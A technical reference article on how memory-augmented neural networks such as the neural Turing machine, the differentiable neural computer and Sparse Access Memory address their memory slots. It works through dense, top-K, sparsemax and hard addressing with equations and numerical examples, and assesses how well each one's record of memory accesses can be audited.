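# Sparse and hard memory addressing for auditable memory-augmented neural networks

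## How a neural network reads and writes an external memory

A memory-augmented neural network is a neural network that reads from and writes to a separate table of numbers as it works. An ordinary recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, has to hold everything it remembers in its internal state. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) point out in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers* that the number of trainable parameters in such a network grows with the square of the size of this state. A separate table can have more rows without the network needing more parameters.

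Numbered rows should also make such a network easier to check. If the network answers a question by fetching facts it stored in rows, an auditor should be able to list the rows it used. The access record lists the rows the network read or wrote at each step and how strongly it accessed each one. But the best-known designs read and write every row a little at every step, so their access records include every row.

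An engineer can shorten the record in four main ways. The first is to limit each access to a fixed number of rows. The second is to replace the usual weighting function with sparsemax, which can output exact zeros. The other two select a single row, either by a random choice that training adjusts through rewards or by Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation of a random draw. Most of the experiments date from 2015 to 2017, and all four methods modify mechanisms that date back to 2014.

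### The controller, the memory and the heads

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) describes the standard parts of a memory-augmented neural network. The controller is the neural network that takes in the input, issues reads and writes, and produces the output. The memory is a matrix $M$ with $N$ rows, called slots, each holding a vector of $W$ numbers. Read heads and write heads connect the controller to the memory. At every step, each head emits one non-negative address weight per slot, which sets how strongly the head reads from or writes to that slot.

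The controller can have its own internal memory or rely entirely on the external one. Graves and colleagues tried both a recurrent controller built from LSTM units (long short-term memory, a standard design that keeps information in gated internal cells) and a feedforward controller, which retains nothing between steps except what it reads back from the external memory. They remarked that the feedforward controller is often more transparent, because its reads and writes are easier to interpret than a recurrent network's internal state. It is also more limited, because with one read head it can transform only one retrieved vector per step.

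A read returns a weighted average of the slots:

$$r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_t(i)\,M_t(i)$$

In the neural Turing machine (NTM), the weights add up to exactly 1. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced its successor, the differentiable neural computer (DNC), whose weights can add up to less than 1. The remainder goes to a null operation that accesses no slot.

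Pérez-Ortiz (2017), in *A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers*, works through a small example in which the second of four memory slots holds the vector (0.2, 0.6, 1.2). Reading with weights of (0, 1, 0, 0) returns that vector exactly. Reading with weights of (0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1) returns (0.15, 0.475, 0.96), which is close to the stored vector but is not in any slot.

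A write has two halves. The head first erases part of what each slot holds and then adds something new:

$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\circ\bigl(\mathbf{1} - w_t(i)\,e_t\bigr) + w_t(i)\,v_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the erase vector, with entries between 0 and 1, $v_t$ is the vector to add, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. A slot loses its old contents completely only if its weight and the erase entries all equal 1. A slot with weight 0 stays as it was. Other values leave a mixture. For example, with weight 0.5 and full erasure, the slot ends up with half its old contents plus half of $v_t$.

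### From a key to address weights

Both machines find slots mainly by content. The controller emits a key vector $k_t$, compares it with every slot, and turns the similarities into weights:

$$w_t(i) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta_t\,K(k_t, M_t(i))\bigr)}{\sum_{j}\exp\bigl(\beta_t\,K(k_t, M_t(j))\bigr)}$$

$K$ is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and $\beta_t$ is a positive key strength that the controller also emits. Softmax exponentiates each score in a list and divides each result by the sum of the results.

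Suppose the four slots of a memory have similarities to the key of 0.6, 0.5, 0.15 and −0.25, and the key strength is 2. Multiplying each similarity by the key strength gives scores of 1.2, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 3.320, 2.718, 1.350 and 0.607, which sum to 7.995. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of about 0.415, 0.340, 0.169 and 0.076. Slot 4 receives 7.6% of the access even though its similarity to the key is negative.

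Raising the key strength from 2 to 10 concentrates the weights, which become roughly 0.725, 0.267, 0.008 and 0.0001. But the exponential of any finite number is positive, so no key strength brings the weight of slot 4 to zero. This is dense addressing, in which every slot gets a weight above zero. Hard addressing selects exactly one slot. With dense addressing, the computation per step also grows in proportion to the number of slots, as Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) observe in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*.

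The NTM passes its content weights, $w^c_t$, through three more operations, so that a head can also move along the memory in order:

$$w^g_t = g_t\,w^c_t + (1-g_t)\,w_{t-1}, \qquad \tilde w_t(i) = \sum_{j} w^g_t(j)\,s_t(i-j), \qquad w_t(i) = \frac{\tilde w_t(i)^{\gamma_t}}{\sum_j \tilde w_t(j)^{\gamma_t}}$$

The gate $g_t$ mixes the new content weights with the weights of the previous step. The shift weights $s_t$ then move the result by a slot or so, wrapping round at the end of the memory. The last operation sharpens the weights with an exponent $\gamma_t$ of at least 1, because the shift can spread them over several slots. Graves and colleagues give the example of shifts of −1, 0 and 1 with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which spread a perfectly focused weight over three slots. A second such shift would leave only 0.66 on the middle slot and spread the rest over four neighbours. Sharpening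 the weights after the first shift with an exponent of 2 raises the middle weight to 0.97 and leaves about 0.015 on each neighbour. Sharpening cannot reduce these weights to exactly zero, because any power of a positive number is positive.

The DNC replaces the shifts with a record of which slots are in use and a record of the order of writing. Each slot has a usage $u_t$ between 0 and 1. A write raises it, and a read can lower it if a free gate $q_t$ opens. For a single read head,

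$$u_t = \bigl(u_{t-1} + w^{w}_{t-1} - u_{t-1}\circ w^{w}_{t-1}\bigr)\circ\bigl(\mathbf{1} - q_t\,w^{r}_{t-1}\bigr)$$

where $w^w$ and $w^r$ are the write and read weights. The machine then sorts the slots from least to most used and offers space for new material in that order. If $\phi_j$ is the $j$-th slot in the sorted list, its allocation weight is

$$a_t(\phi_j) = \bigl(1-u_t(\phi_j)\bigr)\prod_{i<j}u_t(\phi_i)$$

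Three slots with usages 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get allocation weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005. If some slot is entirely unused, the first such slot takes all the weight and the others get exactly zero, so this one component of the DNC can be hard. It does not stay hard for long. The final write weights blend it with a content lookup $c^w_t$, under an allocation gate $g^a_t$ and an overall write gate $g^w_t$:

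$$w^{w}_t = g^{w}_t\bigl(g^{a}_t\,a_t + (1-g^{a}_t)\,c^{w}_t\bigr)$$

Both gates are sigmoid outputs, which approach 0 and 1 but never reach either, so the softmax in $c^w_t$ always adds some weight to every slot.

For the order of writing, the DNC keeps an $N \times N$ link matrix $L_t$, whose entry $(i,j)$ is near 1 if slot $i$ received the write that came straight after the write to slot $j$. A vector $p_t$ tracks how far each slot was the latest to receive a write:

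$$L_t(i,j) = \bigl(1-w^{w}_t(i)-w^{w}_t(j)\bigr)L_{t-1}(i,j) + w^{w}_t(i)\,p_{t-1}(j), \qquad p_t = \Bigl(1-\sum_i w^{w}_t(i)\Bigr)p_{t-1} + w^{w}_t$$

The diagonal of $L_t$ stays at zero. Multiplying the last read weights by $L_t$ moves the focus forward to whatever the network wrote next, $f_t = L_t w^{r}_{t-1}$, and multiplying by the transpose moves it back, $b_t = L_t^{\top} w^{r}_{t-1}$. The read weights mix both with a content lookup $c^r_t$:

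$$w^{r}_t = \pi_t(1)\,b_t + \pi_t(2)\,c^{r}_t + \pi_t(3)\,f_t$$

The three mixing weights $\pi_t$ also come from a softmax, so the content lookup always has a nonzero weight. Olah and Carter, in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), describe the NTM as reading and writing "everywhere, just to different extents", which is also true of the DNC.

### Why the weights are smooth

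Designers build memories this way, even though it is awkward for auditors, because of how neural networks are trained. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates for each adjustable number in the network how much the final error would change if that number moved slightly. Training then moves each number in the direction that lowers the error. For this to work, every operation between the number and the error has to respond to small changes.

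If the controller simply read the slot with the highest score, it would read slot 1 in the four-slot example. Raising slot 2's score from 1.0 to 1.1 would not change the output, so the derivative is zero. Raising it past slot 1's score of 1.2 would make the read jump to slot 2. Pérez-Ortiz makes the same point about step functions in general. Their derivative is zero everywhere except at the step, so gradient descent cannot learn from it.

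With softmax weights that sum to 1, every score has some effect. Holding the contents of the memory fixed, the derivative of the read with respect to the score $s(j)$ of slot $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s(j)} = w(j)\,\bigl(M(j) - r\bigr)$$

Raising a slot's score pulls the read towards what that slot holds, in proportion to the weight the slot already has. If slot 1 holds 10, slot 4 holds 4 and the other two hold 0, the example weights return 4.46. Backpropagation computes that raising slot 1's score by 0.1 would lift the read by about 0.23, so if the right answer was 10, training adjusts the controller to raise that score. The same chain of derivatives runs back through the stored contents to the earlier write weights, so an error at retrieval can also teach the network where it should have stored the item.

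Removing the blur can weaken training, because the formula gives a slot with a weight of exactly zero a derivative of exactly zero. If the network should have read that slot, this read provides no training signal to correct the mistake.

### The tasks

Researchers have tested these machines mostly on small synthetic problems. In the copy task, the network receives a sequence of random binary vectors and then has to reproduce it with no further input. In associative recall, it receives a list of items, then sees one of them again and has to produce the item that came next. Rae and colleagues use the same name for a different task, in which the network receives pairs of keys and values and has to produce the value that belongs to a given key. Scores on "associative recall" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

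The third standard test is bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) generated from a simulated world where people move around and pick things up (*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*). In a typical item, the model reads that John is in the playground and that John picked up the football, then has to give the football's location. The tasks use a vocabulary of about 150 words. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025), which still uses the tasks, describes the small vocabulary as an advantage for systematic evaluation and a possible limit on generalisation.

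The bAbI training data mark which statements bear on each question, so an auditor can compare a network's reads with those statements. The comparison is not always direct. Graves and colleagues fed the stories to the DNC one word at a time, and a DNC need not store one statement per slot. Their best DNC, which used dense addressing, had a mean error of 3.8% across the 20 tasks, against 7.5% for the best earlier network trained on all of them together. This was a strong result in 2016.

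### Two writes into four slots

Accuracy and readability of the memory are separate properties, as a short calculation shows. The memory starts with four empty slots that can each hold one number, and the calculation leaves out erasing. The network first writes 10 with the example weights. It then writes 4 with the same weights in reverse order (0.076, 0.169, 0.340 and 0.415), as if the second item belonged mainly in slot 4.

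| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the dense write of 10 | 4.15 | 3.40 | 1.69 | 0.76 |
| After the dense write of 4 | 4.46 | 4.08 | 3.05 | 2.42 |
| Both writes hard, to slots 1 and 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Reading with the first set of weights, which stored the 10, returns about 3.9. This matches neither stored value; about 3.2 of it comes from the 10 and 0.7 from the 4. Reading with the reversed weights to recover the 4 returns about 3.1, more than half of which (1.8) comes from the 10. With full erasure during the second write, the first read returns about 3.5, which still matches neither value.

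Hard writes keep both values intact, and a hard read of slot 1 returns 10. The reads must also be hard, because dense weights applied to the last row of the table return 4.46, as in the training example.

With dense addressing, an auditor cannot say where the 10 was stored, because part of it went to every slot, or which item slot 3 holds, because it holds some of both. The network can still answer correctly, even though the slots are nearly useless to a person inspecting them. The two blurred reads are different mixtures of the same two numbers, so a controller that has learned the proportions could solve for 10 and 4 exactly.

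The example weights are flatter than those of a well-trained network on an easy task. When Graves and colleagues plotted an NTM's memory use on the copy task, each write focused sharply on one slot, and the reads then visited the same slots in the same order. They call the NTM's interaction with its memory "highly sparse", which must mean that most weights are tiny, because their equations never produce a weight of exactly zero.

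Training may or may not produce that sharpness. Csordás and Schmidhuber found that the DNC's content lookup tends to give noisy, flat weights, because it compares the key with each whole slot, including the part that the network is trying to retrieve and so cannot know. Following the temporal links blurred the weights further with every step, because each step multiplies them by a slightly blurred link matrix. Taguchi and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, show an NTM that had only partly learned to reverse a sequence. It wrote to several slots at a time but read from just one.

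Anyone who wants a list of slots from a dense network therefore has to pick a cut-off. When Graves and colleagues analysed how the DNC solved a block-moving puzzle, they counted a slot as relevant if a read head gave it a weight above 0.01. In the four-slot example, every slot passes that cut-off. With the stronger key, two slots pass, and three would have passed a cut-off of 0.005.

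## What a record of memory accesses must show

A cut-off turns a dense access into a short list of slots, but the list may leave out slots that mattered. It also gives no account of how a slot came to hold its contents, or of whether the network used what it read. An auditor can ask for five properties, which are this reference's working criteria and not a published standard:

1. Few slots. Each access lists a small number of slots, with a limit known in advance.
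2. Nothing hidden. Slots missing from the list contributed exactly nothing to a read, and a write left them exactly as they were.
3. Traceable contents. An auditor can name the particular writes that produced what a slot holds.
4. Dependence on memory. The answer depended on what the memory returned and not on a bypass, in which the controller answers from its own internal state.
5. Readable contents. An auditor can decode the stored vector into something a person understands, such as a fact or an image.

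These criteria match the places where such networks become hard to inspect. La Rosa's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), names three: the controller, the memory, and the classifier, meaning the final layers that produce the answer. The controller turns its input into a vector with no evident meaning (hence readable contents). What the memory stores may correspond to nothing a person would recognise, writes can merge old material with new (hence traceable contents), and reads can be hard to follow (hence few slots and nothing hidden). The classifier combines the controller's output with the reads, so it determines whether the answer depended on the memory at all. La Rosa concedes that a network with a memory is more opaque than the same network without one, and that adding a memory for the sake of interpretability looks counter-intuitive.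 Adding one improves interpretability only if the design deals with these problems.

### Few slots

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, illustrate why a short list of accesses is easier to check. They use softmax to average over the vectors of many words, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the resulting diffuse patterns as difficult to interpret and audit. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. The standard one spreads its attention widely. The other, trained with a penalty that favours sparse attention, attends first to the two digits it has to add and then to the carry, if there is one. This is a toy problem, but a person can check the sparse pattern against the way addition works.

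Dense addressing fails this criterion because it lists every slot. A rule that usually gives short lists can also fail if it doesn't limit their length. Sparsemax gives every slot the same weight when all the scores are equal, as Martins and Astudillo showed in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). In a memory of 1,000 identical blank slots, a sparsemax lookup by content alone lists all of them, each with a weight of 0.001.

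A record of memory accesses can grow long even when the number of slots per access is limited. Rae and colleagues configured their sparse network with four heads that each read four slots, so the record can reach 16 entries per step and 1,600 over 100 steps.

### Nothing hidden

According to Martins and Astudillo, it is common to treat softmax weights below some threshold as zero. If an auditor applies such a threshold to the record after the network has run, the record no longer describes what the network did.

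Suppose a read gives one slot a weight of 0.5 and 1,000 other slots 0.0005 each, for a total of 1. A record with a cut-off of 0.01, which Graves and colleagues used to analyse the DNC, lists only the first slot and omits half the weight.

The effect of leaving slots out of the record depends on what those slots hold. Suppose each slot holds a single number, and the trimmed record lists only slot 1, with weight 0.5 and contents 10. With this same record, the read returns 5 if the other slots all hold 0, 10 if they all hold 10, and 0 if they all hold −10.

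A more sophisticated trimming rule does not help here. La Rosa built a simplified DNC with dense weights and counted a slot as read if its weight was above the average for that access and among the $k$ highest. In the example the average is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so this rule also lists one slot, whatever the value of $k$. Lowering the cut-off below 0.0005 brings back all 1,001 slots. The auditor could also record the total hidden weight, which would show that half the read came from unlisted slots, but not which ones.

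The larger the memory, the more of the total weight a cut-off can hide. With 50 slots and weights that sum to 1, a cut-off of 0.01 can hide at most 0.49 of the weight, because at least one slot must exceed it. With more than 100 slots, all the weights can fall below the cut-off, which leaves the record empty.

Trimming also hides changes to the memory. If 1,000 successive writes each touch a slot with weight 0.0005 and full erasure, the slot keeps $(1-0.0005)^{1000}$ of its original contents, or about 61%. The writes erase the other 39%, but the trimmed record does not list them for that slot.

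The remedy is to trim the access itself, as Rae and colleagues do by setting the small weights to zero before the read, so the discarded slots never enter the average. The network normally has to train under this restriction. In *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016) took a network trained with dense addressing and ran it with hard addressing, and its mean error on bAbI rose from 12.81% to 57.21%.

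Even an exact list covers only what the read returned. The unlisted slots were also candidates, and if one of them had matched the key better, the network would have read it instead. An auditor who wants to know why the network selected slot 7 also needs the scores of the slots it didn't select.

### Traceable contents

The write equation shows how many writes a slot can contain. If the memory starts at zero, repeated substitution gives

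$$M_t(i) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s(i)\,v_s \circ \prod_{u=s+1}^{t}\bigl(\mathbf{1} - w_u(i)\,e_u\bigr)$$

where $w_s$ here stands for the write weights at step $s$. Each term is one write, reduced by every later erasure of the same slot. With dense addressing, $w_s(i)$ is above zero for every write, so after 500 writes a slot can hold a mixture of 500 vectors. An auditor with the full log could compute the share of each, but could not point to one of them as the source.

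Zeros in the write weights remove terms from the sum. Hard addressing removes the most because each write goes to a single slot, but a slot can still hold content from several writes. If three hard writes go to the same slot and each erases half of what was there, the slot then holds $v_3 + 0.5\,v_2 + 0.25\,v_1$. This can happen in the hard-addressing network that Gulcehre and colleagues built, because its controller learns how much to erase. Only a write with weight 1 and full erasure removes everything the slot held before.

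Rae and colleagues use a different write rule. Their controller divides each write between the slots it has just read and the least recently accessed slot. It adds the new vector to the existing contents of the slots it has just read, but clears the least recently accessed slot before writing to it. A slot's contents therefore depend on everything written to it since it was last cleared. During training, their program logs these changes and reverses them to recover earlier states of the memory, instead of storing a full copy for each step. The same kind of log would let an auditor reconstruct the memory at any step of a run.

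La Rosa prevents mixing in another way. The simplified DNC writes to the least used slots and never searches for similar existing contents, and the thesis recommends a memory large enough that the network rarely has to overwrite anything.

### Dependence on memory

A record of memory accesses can include the relevant slot even when the network's answer didn't depend on it. Suppose a network reads the slot that holds "John is in the playground" and answers "playground". If the controller's own state also contains John's location, the network might have given the same answer with the slot blank.

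The design of many of these networks allows this. Rae and colleagues join the output of the LSTM controller, $h_t$, to the read $r_t$ and pass both through a linear layer. Leaving out a constant, this amounts to

$$y_t = A\,h_t + B\,r_t$$

where training sets the matrices $A$ and $B$. If $B\,r_t$ is negligible, and the LSTM also ignores the earlier reads that it receives as input, the network still produces a full record of reads that had no effect on the answer. La Rosa's simplified DNC has a similar direct connection. During training it randomly sets parts of the controller's output to zero, which encourages the network to use the memory, but La Rosa accepts that the classifier may still ignore the memory in some cases.

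Gulcehre and colleagues observed a less obvious failure in preliminary experiments. Each slot in their network holds contents, which the controller writes during a run, and an address vector, which is learned in training and then stays fixed. A read returns both. Some networks learned to use the address vectors as extra fixed parameters and did not use the contents. In such a network, the answer depends on the read but not on anything the network stored during the run. Gulcehre and colleagues countered this with a training penalty that pushes the read heads towards slots that the write heads have also visited.

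The choice of slot can itself carry information. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) use the term "combinatorial shortcut" for cases where later layers get information from the pattern of attention weights as well as from the items those weights select. A fixed address vector makes this shortcut easy because the controller can use the vector to identify which slot was read.

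A recurrent controller can bypass the memory by carrying earlier facts in its own state. A feedforward controller has to read those facts from the memory, but it could still guess the answer from the question alone. Neither problem depends on how many slots an access touches.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They consider a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A short access record that matches the story is very plausible, so if the network bypasses its memory, the record is more misleading than one nobody can read. Related networks show a similar risk. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention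 Interpretable?*, found that removing the most heavily weighted item usually left a text classifier's decision unchanged.

### Readable contents

A record can meet the other four criteria without showing what the stored contents mean. In the network of Gulcehre and colleagues, each of the 120 slots holds 28 numbers for its contents and 16 for its address. An auditor might establish that the network read only slot 17, that a single write filled it, and that removing it changes the answer, but still not know what the 28 numbers mean.

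Knowing when the network wrote the vector may not show which words the vector describes. A recurrent controller carries information forward, so the vector it writes while reading one word may describe several earlier ones. When La Rosa scored single words, the highest scores sometimes went to later steps, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence, because an LSTM holds similar information at neighbouring steps.

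In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of mixing in text classifiers. They calculated how widely the influence on each internal vector was spread over the input words, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has equal influence). Across three datasets and two architectures, the averages ran from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. They concluded that sparse weights may identify the internal vectors that matter, but they found no plausible way to trace those vectors back to a small set of influential words. Their classifiers had no writable memory, but they produced internal vectors in much the same way that a recurrent controller produces the vectors it stores.

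Decoding the contents is therefore a separate task. *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms* (2019) described the workings of memory modules as poorly studied. It proposed a method for analysing their cells and tried the method on reversing sequences and evaluating arithmetic expressions.

Another option is to control what goes into the slots. In Memory Wrap, an image-classification design in La Rosa's thesis, each slot holds the vector of one known training example, and the controller does not determine what is stored. An auditor can look at the images behind the slots that the network read to see where each vector came from, but not which features of the image the network used.

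### What each addressing rule guarantees

The table shows what follows from the addressing rule alone when the memory has $N$ slots, the weights sum to at most 1, and the rule governs both reads and writes.

| Addressing | Few slots | Nothing hidden | Traceable contents | Dependence on memory | Readable contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, full record | No: lists all $N$ | Yes, because it lists all $N$ | No: every write reaches every slot | No | No |
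| Dense, record trimmed at 0.01 | Yes: fewer than 100 | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed number $K$ | Yes: at most $K$ | Yes | Partly: each write reaches few slots, but writes can mix | No | No |
| Sparsemax | No: anywhere from 1 to $N$ | Yes | Partly: as above, but with no limit on slots per write | No | No |
| Hard | Yes: exactly one | Yes | Partly: one slot per write, but old contents can remain | No | No |

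The last two columns are the same for every addressing rule because a rule only sets weights. It doesn't control the path from the controller to the answer, or what the numbers in a slot represent. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verification, and these two properties can only be verified by testing the trained network. They also argue for measuring faithfulness by degree, which suits dependence on memory because an answer can depend partly on a read and partly on the controller's state.

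The guarantees for sparse and hard addressing hold only if the rule acts on the final weights. Replacing softmax with sparsemax in the NTM's content lookup would not be enough, because the NTM then mixes the result with the previous step's weights and shifts it. Suppose the lookup picks the same single slot at every step, the gate mixes in some of the previous weights, and the shifts of −1, 0 and 1 all have positive weight. The first access touches three slots, the second touches five, and the 64th touches every slot in a 128-slot memory.

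## Limiting each access to a fixed number of slots

A designer can keep softmax and still shorten the access record by limiting each head to the slots that match best. Sparse Access Memory (SAM), which Rae and colleagues built in 2016, does this. It closely resembles the NTM with an LSTM controller, but each head reads only K slots, usually 4 or 8, regardless of memory size. Rae and colleagues also tried K = 16 and found no significant difference in performance on their small tasks.

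### Reading the K best matches

The controller emits a key, as in the NTM. SAM keeps the K largest content weights, sets the rest to zero and averages only the chosen slots:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \tilde w_t(s_i)\,M_t(s_i)$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are the chosen slots and $\tilde w_t$ holds the weights that survive. In the four-slot example with K = 2, SAM keeps slots 1 and 2, whose weights of 0.415 and 0.340 add up to only 0.755.

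The value read depends on whether the network then rescales the kept weights to sum to 1. Rae and colleagues describe keeping the largest entries and zeroing the others, but do not mention rescaling. Chandar, Ahn and colleagues (2016) do rescale in *Hierarchical Memory Networks*, because they compute the softmax over only the chosen slots. If the slots hold 10, 0, 0 and 4, the dense read is 4.46. The kept weights give 4.15 without rescaling and 5.50 when rescaled to 0.550 and 0.450.

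SAM's speed suggests that it rescales too, at least when it uses a fast search. Calculating the weight 0.415 requires the sum of all four exponentials, and a fast search can't compute that sum because it skips most of the slots.

This matters to an auditor because the guarantee that unlisted slots contribute nothing to the read holds in full only if the network rescales the weights. Suppose the score of slot 3 rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Slot 3 remains in third place, so the record still lists slots 1 and 2. But the sum of the exponentials grows, so without rescaling the weight of slot 1 falls to 0.365 and the read falls from 4.15 to 3.65. With rescaling, the read stays at 5.50.

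Training sends error signals only through the K chosen rows. With rescaled weights, raising the score of slot 1 changes the read at a rate of 2.48, raising the score of slot 2 changes it at a rate of −2.48, and the scores of slots 3 and 4 have no effect. Suppose the right answer was 4, which is what slot 4 holds. Training will shift weight from slot 1 to slot 2, because that lowers the read from 5.50 towards 4, but no error signal reaches slot 4, which would have been the better choice. Slot 4 can be chosen only if a change to the key, made for other reasons, happens to raise its score into the top K. Dense addressing would have pushed slot 4's score in the right direction, though only weakly (a rate of −0.035).

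A conference reviewer of the paper by Rae and colleagues objected that choosing the top K is not a smooth operation, although the paper often describes the model as smooth. The reviewer pointed to an earlier memory network that read a single slot and worked less well than its smooth version, and asked where SAM would fail. Chandar and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the correct fact to the chosen slots during training, but this requires labels for the correct fact, which SAM did not have.

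A fixed K also makes some records too long and others too short. With K = 4, a record lists four slots even if one takes nearly all the weight and the other three hardly matter, while a question that depends on six slots needs more than one head or step. Sparsemax lets the number of slots listed vary with the scores.

### Writing to the slots just read or to the oldest slot

SAM does not search for a place to write. Two equations govern how it divides each write between the slots just read and the least recently accessed slot:

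$$w^{w}_t = \alpha_t\bigl(\rho_t\,\tilde w^{r}_{t-1} + (1-\rho_t)\,\mathbb{I}_t\bigr), \qquad M_t(i) = \bigl(1-\mathbb{I}_t(i)\bigr)M_{t-1}(i) + w^{w}_t(i)\,v_t$$

Here $\mathbb{I}_t$ is 1 for the least recently accessed slot and 0 for the others. The controller emits the vector $v_t$ and two gates. The write gate $\alpha_t$ sets how much to write, and $\rho_t$ divides the write between the two destinations. A write from one head touches at most K + 1 slots. Rae and colleagues considered letting the controller search for similar contents to overwrite, but this causes trouble when the memory is still empty.

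Suppose the head has just read slots 1 and 2 with the rescaled weights, and slot 4 is the oldest. The network now writes the number 6 with the write gate at 1, and 90% of the write goes to the slots just read.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Write weight | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.1 |
| After the write | 12.97 | 2.43 | 0 | 0.6 |

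Slot 1 now holds a mixture of the old 10 and about half of the 6, and it keeps both until SAM clears it. To correct a fact, the controller has to add the difference between the new vector and the old one. But SAM writes the same vector to all K slots, scaled by their weights, so a correction that is right for one slot may introduce errors in the others.

Slot 4 received a tenth of the write but lost all of its earlier contents, because the network clears the oldest slot regardless of either gate, even when the write gate is zero. A record that lists only write weights would show 0.1 or nothing for slot 4 and omit the loss of its earlier contents. An auditable record needs a separate entry for each slot that the network clears.

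Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) introduced this way of writing in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*. They noted the same side effect, that when the write goes to a slot already in use, the least used contents "simply get erased". Their network had to learn new handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection within a single run, with the labels reshuffled for each run. With five characters per run, it classified 82.8% correctly the second time it saw a character and 98.1% the tenth time, against 49.5% and 62.5% for an LSTM without external memory. The same network with the NTM's standard addressing did worse. However, the reads in Santoro and colleagues' network were dense, and because part of every write follows the previous read weights, the writes were dense too. The rule for choosing old slots therefore gives a short list only if the reads are already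 sparse.

To find the oldest slot, SAM keeps the slots in a ring, ordered by their last access. An access moves a slot to the back, and a write takes the slot at the front, so neither operation has to scan the memory. An access counts only if its weight exceeds a small threshold, typically 0.005, so a slot that a head read with a weight of 0.004 appears in the record but can still be the next one that SAM clears. If SAM clears one slot per step in a memory of N slots, an item that the network never reads again stays in memory for at most about N steps.

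The SAM paper's formula for choosing which slot to clear has an error in its notation. It selects the slot with the smallest usage, but Rae and colleagues define SAM's usage as the number of steps since the last access. Anyone who implements the formula as written would therefore clear the most recently accessed slot. The paper's text and appendix make clear that the formula should select the least recently accessed one.

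### The undo log as a write journal

Training requires the memory's contents at every step, because the derivatives of a read depend on what the slots held at the time. SAM logs each change to the memory and, in the backward pass, undoes the changes one by one, from the last step to the first. This recovers the earlier contents without storing a full copy per step, which would take about two million numbers for 64,000 slots of 32 numbers each.

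To undo a step, the program must identify the slots it changed and restore their earlier contents. It needs a stored copy of what the cleared slot held, because the network doesn't keep that anywhere else. It could reverse the additions by subtracting them, but a stored copy is safer because subtraction can leave rounding errors. With K = 4 and one head, a step changes at most five slots, or 160 numbers.

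Rae and colleagues present the method as a way to save physical memory, but we can infer from how it works that this log is also a reversible journal of writes. They describe how, after the backward pass has returned the memory to its starting state, the program can apply the same changes again to recover its final state.

An auditor who wants to know where the contents of slot 7 at step 500 came from would work back from that step through the journal's record of changes to the slot, until reaching the last time SAM cleared it. The auditor can also use the journal to recover the contents SAM cleared, which are no longer in the memory.

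This journal needs additions before it can serve as an access record. Training uses the stored changes only until the backward pass ends. In ordinary use there is no backward pass, so the program has no reason to store changes unless someone adds logging, and the log grows with the length of the run. The journal also omits reads, which need their own entries for the slot numbers and weights. *pytorch-dnc*, a third-party implementation of SAM, the DNC and a sparse version of the DNC, nearly supplies these entries. Its debug option returns the positions read, the read and write weights and the usage of the slots at each step. It also returns the full contents of the memory at each step instead of the changes, which is convenient for a hundred slots but very wasteful for a million.

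### When the search misses the best match

An exact search for the K best matches must compare the key with every slot. SAM can instead use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, a data structure that narrows the search to a small part of the memory. For short vectors, Rae and colleagues used randomised k-d trees, which repeatedly divide the stored vectors into regions and search the regions near the key. For long vectors, they used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. Search time grows with the logarithm of the number of slots. The program updates the index at every write and rebuilds it after every N insertions to keep it from becoming unbalanced. No gradients pass through the index.

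Such an index can miss the best match, so the auditor can no longer assume that the slots the network read were the best matches for the key. The record of what the network read remains exact, because only the slots that the index returned enter the average. Suppose a network stores John's old location in one slot and his current location in another, and the controller emits a key that fits the current one better. If the index returns only the old one, the network gives the wrong answer and the record accurately lists the slot behind it. An auditor might blame the controller for a bad key when the search was at fault. Logging the keys as well lets the auditor check. The auditor can use the journal to restore the memory as it stood at that step, run an exact search with the logged key, and compare the slots it returns with those in the record.

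Chandar and colleagues measured how much approximate search can reduce accuracy. Their network answered factual questions by picking one of the 108,442 facts in its memory. The table shows the network's accuracy with several ways of choosing the slots.

| Search | Slots kept per question | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (softmax over the whole memory) | 108,442 | 59.5% |
| Exact | 10 | 62.2% |
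| Exact | 1,000 | 59.6% |
| Approximate, by clustering | about 20,000 | 51.5% |
| Approximate, by hashing | about 20,000 | 40.2% |
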